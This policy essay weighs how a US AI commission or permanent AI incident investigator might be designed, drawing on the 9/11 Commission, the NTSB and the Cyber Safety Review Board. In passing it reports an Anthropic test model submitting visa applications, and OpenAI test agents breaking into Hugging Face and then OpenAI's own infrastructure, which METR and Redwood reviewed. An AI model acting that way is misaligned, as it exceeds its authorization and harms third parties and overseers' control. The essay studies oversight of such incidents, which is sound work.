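The choice of advisers creates a conflict of interest. Trump's first appointments to the council, in March 2026, included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Such advisers can get facts that academics can't, but stricter rules on "accountability" would apply to their own companies. NSCAI had a similar membership, though it mostly advised the government on what to buy and fund. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's purpose as helping to strengthen American leadership in science and technology, which also doesn't encourage members to focus on danger.

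The task force has been quicker to warn companies than to make policy. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to report hacks and other problems early. According to a White House account of the October meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

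The administration has missed short AI deadlines before. A December 2025 executive order gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to take several steps against state AI laws. More than a month later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found three of the steps still undone or unannounced. One was guidance from the FTC, whose chairman now helps lead the task force.

### What a short deadline costs

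Of the possible harms from short deadlines, lost accuracy is the hardest to find in these cases. The California group worked fast, and its main claims about risk have held up. But most of these panels summarized public evidence or recommended policies, so they made few factual claims that later events could overturn. Haste is more dangerous for an inquiry that has to discover hidden facts, as the Roberts Commission did after Pearl Harbor. None of these panels had to do that, but an AI panel asked to find out whether a company had concealed a dangerous test result would face the same risk.

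Short deadlines do little to limit the range of topics a panel covers, since members can add a chapter for each new topic. The House task force covered fifteen areas in ten months, and Canada's sprint covered most of AI policy in one month.

Panels on short deadlines give up depth and agreement. A panel that makes six recommendations on a subject as large as healthcare can do little more than say it deserves attention. The members of Canada's panel had no time to work out which of their separate proposals conflicted. Legislators can't easily act on such advice, because somebody still has to do the detailed work and settle the disagreements.

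### Is a quick report worth more than a thorough one?

The argument for working quickly is that evidence about AI soon goes out of date. UK AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every five months. At that rate, it would grow to about 1.7 times its starting value over a four-month panel, 12 times over eighteen months, and more than 70 times over the 31 months NSCAI took.

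New AI results can arrive too late even for expert panels with a good process. Yoshua Bengio's international panel stopped taking new evidence for its first full report on December 5, 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were much better than many experts had expected. Bengio added a note to the front of the report, published in January 2025, saying that the risks might be greater than the text implied. Later that year, the panel began publishing short updates between its yearly editions.

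Some parts of a report become outdated faster than others. A table of test scores may stay current for only a few months. California's advice that companies should report serious incidents doesn't depend on which model is strongest, and SB 53 would make as much sense if models had improved twice as fast. NSCAI's advice on chipmaking machines stayed relevant through several generations of AI for the same reason. A panel that takes eighteen months could still produce a useful report if it focused on institutions and incentives and left the measurements to a testing office that can repeat them.

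Thoroughness also matters more when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with the reorganization of intelligence that Posner opposed. A new AI regulator or a permanent ban on state laws would be hard to undo, while a duty to publish safety plans would be much easier to amend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three competing views of where AI is heading and concludes that policymakers have to act before they know which is right. If so, it makes sense to move quickly on measures that would be useful under all three and to study other measures for longer.

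In these cases, though, when a report arrived mattered more than how long it took to write. NSCAI was the slowest panel, but it fed its advice into each year's defense bill. California's report arrived with three months left in the legislative session and a bill still open to amendment. The House task force took about as long as California's group but reported seventeen days before its Congress ended. Several new proposals set similar deadlines. According to MeriTalk (2026), a bipartisan bill would create a commission on AI and the economy that would deliver an interim report within seven months. Because the seven months would run from an arbitrary start date, the report could arrive just before a vote or just after one.

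## How could a new AI commission or investigator avoid a bad start?

When Zoë Baird proposed a congressional AI commission in October 2026, she hoped it would leave a new Congress ready to regulate AI by spring. Baird, who advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo during the Biden administration, wants a broad membership. Baird would include the congressional leaders of the technology, commerce and national security committees, former officials, public-interest groups, companies (AI developers among them) and independent experts. Congress would ask them four questions:

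- What should the federal government do about AI, what abilities does it lack, and what emergency steps could it take in the meantime?
- What are the duties of the companies that develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, federal agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

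The first report would be due in six months, or about 182 days. The 9/11 Commission held its first hearing 124 days after President Bush signed the law creating it. A new commission that started as slowly would have about 58 days left to hear witnesses, settle disagreements and write. The 9/11 Commission issued its first interim report on day 223, almost six weeks too late for Baird's timetable. Even on schedule, a commission that Congress created in January 2027 would report in July, later than the spring date Baird hoped for.

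Baird's best evidence that six months can be enough is a task force at the Markle Foundation, a private charity she used to run. The foundation convened it in April 2002, while the White House was still resisting an official inquiry, and within six months it had described how intelligence agencies could move from sharing information only with those who needed it to sharing it by default. Agencies began to adopt its ideas, and the 9/11 Commission took them up over the next 20 months. Baird doesn't propose a budget or staff, or discuss subpoenas.

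Baird is praising her own organization, but the task force does have a link to the Commission, because Philip Zelikow was its executive director before he ran the Commission's staff. The task force had an easier job than the Commission, since it was designing a policy and did not need secret files or testimony from unwilling witnesses. It already had an institution to pay for it and didn't have to wait for Congress to choose its members.

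Six months may therefore be enough for part of Baird's agenda. A first report could cover the government's abilities, since officials already hold most of the evidence. Agreements with China and the legal duties of developers would probably take longer. A private group could start work on those two topics now, though Zelikow's Covid group did similar groundwork for a national commission that Congress never created.

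### Three reviewers and six days

Baird's commission would advise on future rules. It would not be well suited to investigating a particular incident, such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the public learned of the break-in only because the two companies chose to disclose it. No existing policy on frontier models would have required them to tell even the government.

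OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident. According to a METR statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, mostly on events between July 7 and July 13. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI had conducted its investigation. OpenAI could redact their report, but the reviewers said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

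The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their analysis ran to 91 pages and that OpenAI's own report, released the same day, ran to 37. They published the analysis on August 26, just over six weeks after the period they studied. A government commission could have matched that speed only if it already had staff.

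The narrow terms still left out questions the public had reason to ask. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, particularly wanted to know what happened between Hugging Face repelling the intrusion and OpenAI discovering it. That question is largely about OpenAI's conduct, and the reviewers could not examine the company's investigation. METR wants independent researchers to lead or check future investigations of this kind, with permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

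### An accident board for AI

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want a permanent federal investigator to do the job. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they say no agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to establish the technical facts and examine OpenAI's conduct. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The NTSB can compel evidence and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for its investigations.

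Arnold and Llerena would also protect developers. An investigation could open only after a clear trigger and would have to stay within the scope of the incident. The law would shield some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that several did not repeat the same work.

The NTSB's way of working with companies is also worth copying. The board lets airlines and manufacturers take part in an investigation and contribute their engineers, but its own staff and members write the findings. People suing for damages can't use the board's reports as evidence, so a company has less to fear from helping.

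Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a similar plan in September (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board's five members would need Senate confirmation and serve five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. They could subpoena witnesses and investigate near misses as well as successful hacks. But their reviews would cover hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and lawyers could dispute whether a private company like Hugging Face qualifies. An AI model that gave dangerous medical advice would presumably fall outside the board's remit.

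Markey's board would not assign legal fault, but its reports could still name a company and describe its mistakes. An earlier federal board did this with Microsoft without deciding whether the company had broken the law.

### The rise and fall of the Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of a cyber review board in 2021, also modeled on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The Department of Homeland Security opened it the next year as the Cyber Safety Review Board. Government officials and industry experts served on it part-time. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to answer its questions.

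The board didn't fully control its agenda either. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into several federal agencies. It reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead, and never published a review of SolarWinds.

Its best-known report, from April 2024, was about Microsoft. In 2023 Chinese hackers had read the email of senior American officials, including Raimondo, through Microsoft's cloud service. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The hackers had used a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired, and the company still did not know how they had obtained it. Microsoft had also published a probable explanation that it later realized was wrong, but it corrected this only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

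The report was candid and had some effect. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that June that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in it. Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate even without a subpoena, because the federal government is a major customer. An AI company with few government contracts might cooperate less.

Critics had already questioned the board's independence at a January 2024 hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Some board members worked for competitors of the companies under review. The deputy chair, a Google executive, stepped aside from the Microsoft review.

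In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators asked the department to reestablish the board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. Because the board was based on an executive order, the department did not need Congress's permission to dismiss its members.

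| Body | Lifespan | Members | Power to compel evidence | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baird's commission | Temporary, with a first report in six months | Lawmakers, former officials, companies, public-interest groups and experts | – | Advise Congress on AI |
| Arnold and Llerena's investigator | Permanent | – | Documents and testimony | Investigate serious AI incidents |
| Markey's board | Permanent | Five, with at most three from one party | Subpoenas for witnesses | Investigate hacks by AI agents |
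| Cyber Safety Review Board | 2022 to January 2025 | Officials and industry experts, part-time | None | Review major cyber incidents |

A dash means that the proposal does not specify this.

### Money and staff on the first day

Congress could put the full budget in the law that creates the new body. The 9/11 Commission waited 127 days for Bush to offer it more money, and a delay that long would take up most of a six-month commission's term. The evidence supports early funding mainly as a way to save time, because nobody has traced a particular gap in the 9/11 report to the budget.

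A new commission would have a modest cost. The 9/11 Commission eventually received $15 million, worth roughly $26 million today. A permanent investigator would cost more, though perhaps much less than the NTSB, which has about 400 employees and received about $140 million in 2024. The law creating either body would have to provide the money. H.R. 9363, the House bill on the government's AI testing center, would not. The money should also come from a neutral source. The 9/11 Commission drew its opening budget from the intelligence agencies' funds, and an AI body that accepted free computing from developers would have a similar problem.

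Staff are harder to arrange than money. Kean waited about three and a half months for the clearances he needed, which would be more than half of Baird's timetable. NASA avoided this kind of delay after the loss of Columbia because it had decided years earlier which officeholders would form an investigation board. Congress could likewise reserve a secure office and keep a list of AI specialists who already have clearances and have agreed to serve at short notice.

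Borrowing people from CAISSI, the testing center, would be quicker still, but the center has few to spare. Borrowed staff may also be too gentle with their employers, as some were on the 9/11 Commission. An AI commission could reduce that risk by keeping staff away from chapters about organizations they expect to return to, but it would lose some expertise where it most needs it.

### Who can demand evidence, and who should sit in judgment?

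The case for subpoena power is clearest when an inquiry has to uncover facts that someone would prefer to hide. It helped the 9/11 Commission correct the record on the air defenses. But the Roberts Commission on Pearl Harbor had it and still made errors, and other inquiries have done well without it. Baird's commission could answer most of her four questions from public evidence and voluntary testimony, but an incident investigator could not safely rely on either.

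A subpoena is also useless if the evidence no longer exists. LaRoche (2026) writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. Requiring developers to preserve records and a copy of the model after a serious incident would probably help investigators more in the first week than the power to summon witnesses. Storing that material securely costs money, and people would disagree about which incidents count.

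The main drawback of subpoenas is delay. A company can challenge one in court, and a six-month commission might close before the judge rules. The 9/11 Commission's voting rule is a reasonable protection against partisan use, but it also lets five members voting together block an awkward request.

Checking candidates for conflicts of interest before appointing them takes comparatively few resources. Such checks might have prevented the 9/11 Commission from losing Henry Kissinger and George Mitchell, though their departures set it back less than three weeks. Britain's child abuse inquiry provides stronger evidence, because it lost its first two chairs to such conflicts. An appointing official could require candidates to disclose their clients, shares and recent employers, and could then publish the answers along with the candidates' names.

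For an AI commission, strict conflict-of-interest checks would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Having one member step aside, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did, works when a body reviews one company at a time. It would not work for a commission writing rules for the whole industry, because an employee of any large developer would have a stake in almost every chapter. Baird wants developers among the members. Developers could instead testify and comment on drafts without a vote, which would keep most of their knowledge but lose some of their support.

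### Deadlines, extensions and the work after the report

Suppose Congress created a commission on February 1, 2027, and gave it eighteen months, as it gave the 9/11 Commission. The report would be due on August 1, 2028, three months before a presidential election. A six-month deadline would fall on August 1, 2027, when Congress is usually in recess. If the deadline were nine months after the members' first meeting, and they met by April, they would report around New Year, as Congress returned and ten months before the election.

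The 2004 campaign probably helped the 9/11 Commission's recommendations become law, which weakens the case for keeping a report clear of elections. A better aim is to report while lawmakers still have time to use the findings, which the 2024 House task force failed to do. If the deadline is counted from the first meeting, slow appointments don't reduce the time members have to work. But officials who dislike an inquiry could then delay it indefinitely by not naming members, so the law would also need a deadline for appointments.

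An extension clause would let commissioners add time without asking Congress. The 9/11 Commission probably wrote a better report because of its sixty extra days, but it had to fight for them in Congress. Congress could allow a single extension of sixty or ninety days if, say, seven of ten commissioners voted for it. The clause should also add money and leave the closing period intact, since the 2004 extension shortened it.

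Members would be tempted to treat the later date as the real deadline, and Jordan Tama's research suggests that delay reduces an inquiry's influence. An interim report at the original deadline would limit both problems.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to advise on defending the country against cyberattacks, is the best recent example of how to follow up on a report. It made 82 recommendations in March 2020. Four months later, its staff published *Legislative Proposals* (2020), which turned its advice into 54 proposals ready for lawmakers to use. Senator Angus King, its co-chair, and others later filed amendments to a defense bill to carry out more than a dozen of the recommendations, according to PubKGroup's *Lawmakers Push Cyber Updates in Senate Defense Bill*. Baird's plan to include sitting lawmakers would make this follow-up work easier, though they may have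 less time for the investigation.

The 9/11 Commission's members had to follow up on their recommendations as private citizens. Keeping a few of a new commission's staff for two years to do this work would be fairly cheap. But former members may grade the government on whether it obeyed their recommendations rather than on whether it made progress, as Falkenrath suspected the 9/11 Commission's members did in 2005. Congress's audit office could check the results instead, since it would not be defending its own recommendations.

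### Could a new body do more harm than good?

Some politicians may support a commission because it lets them postpone a decision. Eric Burlison, a Republican congressman from Missouri, asked at a December 2 hearing what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed by then. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Burlison wanted to find out where existing laws fall short before considering new ones. A commission would add at least six months.

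Baird would do some things immediately, including placing independent reviewers inside AI companies and requiring a government safety review. Congress can also investigate without waiting for a commission. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants Congress to examine systemic failures with regulation in mind. House Democrats promised at the December hearing to open investigations in January.

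Committees already have subpoena power and staff, but the other party can dismiss their findings more easily than a commission's. Committees should start now and hand their evidence to a commission later, much as Congress's Joint Inquiry did for the 9/11 Commission. Delay would be much more dangerous if the founding law also suspended other AI rules until the commission reported.

A permanent investigator is vulnerable in a different way, since a hostile administration can weaken it. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members in a day. Around 1,000 workers have left CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, following budget cuts, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). A body established by law is harder to close. In his first term, Trump repeatedly proposed ending the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, but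 Congress kept funding it.

Fixed terms offer less protection to individual members. Trump removed Alvin Brown from the NTSB in May 2025, before Brown's term ended, and could presumably try the same with members of Markey's board. A temporary commission is less exposed because it finishes sooner.

The regulated industry could also capture a permanent body. An investigator that needs developers' engineers to explain every incident may come to see incidents as those engineers do. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers, but it can punish them. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation after the company discussed the case with reporters without permission. An AI investigator would need a similar sanction and enough technical staff to notice wrong explanations. Like the NTSB, it would still need Congress to act on its advice.

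The hardest objection is that companies might become less willing to help. OpenAI let METR's reviewers into its offices and showed them material that a lawyer might have advised it to withhold. If every document could lead to a subpoena or a lawsuit, a developer might write less down and share less with outsiders. Protection from damages claims would reduce that fear but not remove it, because prosecutors and state attorneys general could still bring cases.

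So far, legal pressure has not stopped companies from joining voluntary safety efforts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face incident. California followed around the start of October. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes companies beginning to adopt Trump's voluntary safety framework at the same time. A few months is too short to show how companies would behave under a permanent investigator, and joining a framework reveals much less than opening their files would.

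Congress could lower the risk by separating testing from investigation. CAISI would go on testing models by agreement, and a separate investigator would use its legal powers only after a serious incident. The investigator would need a rule against demanding CAISI's ordinary test results, or developers would treat the two offices as one. The rule would keep some useful evidence from the investigator, but voluntary access is already fragile. Britain's institute found this even though it had no legal powers for companies to fear.
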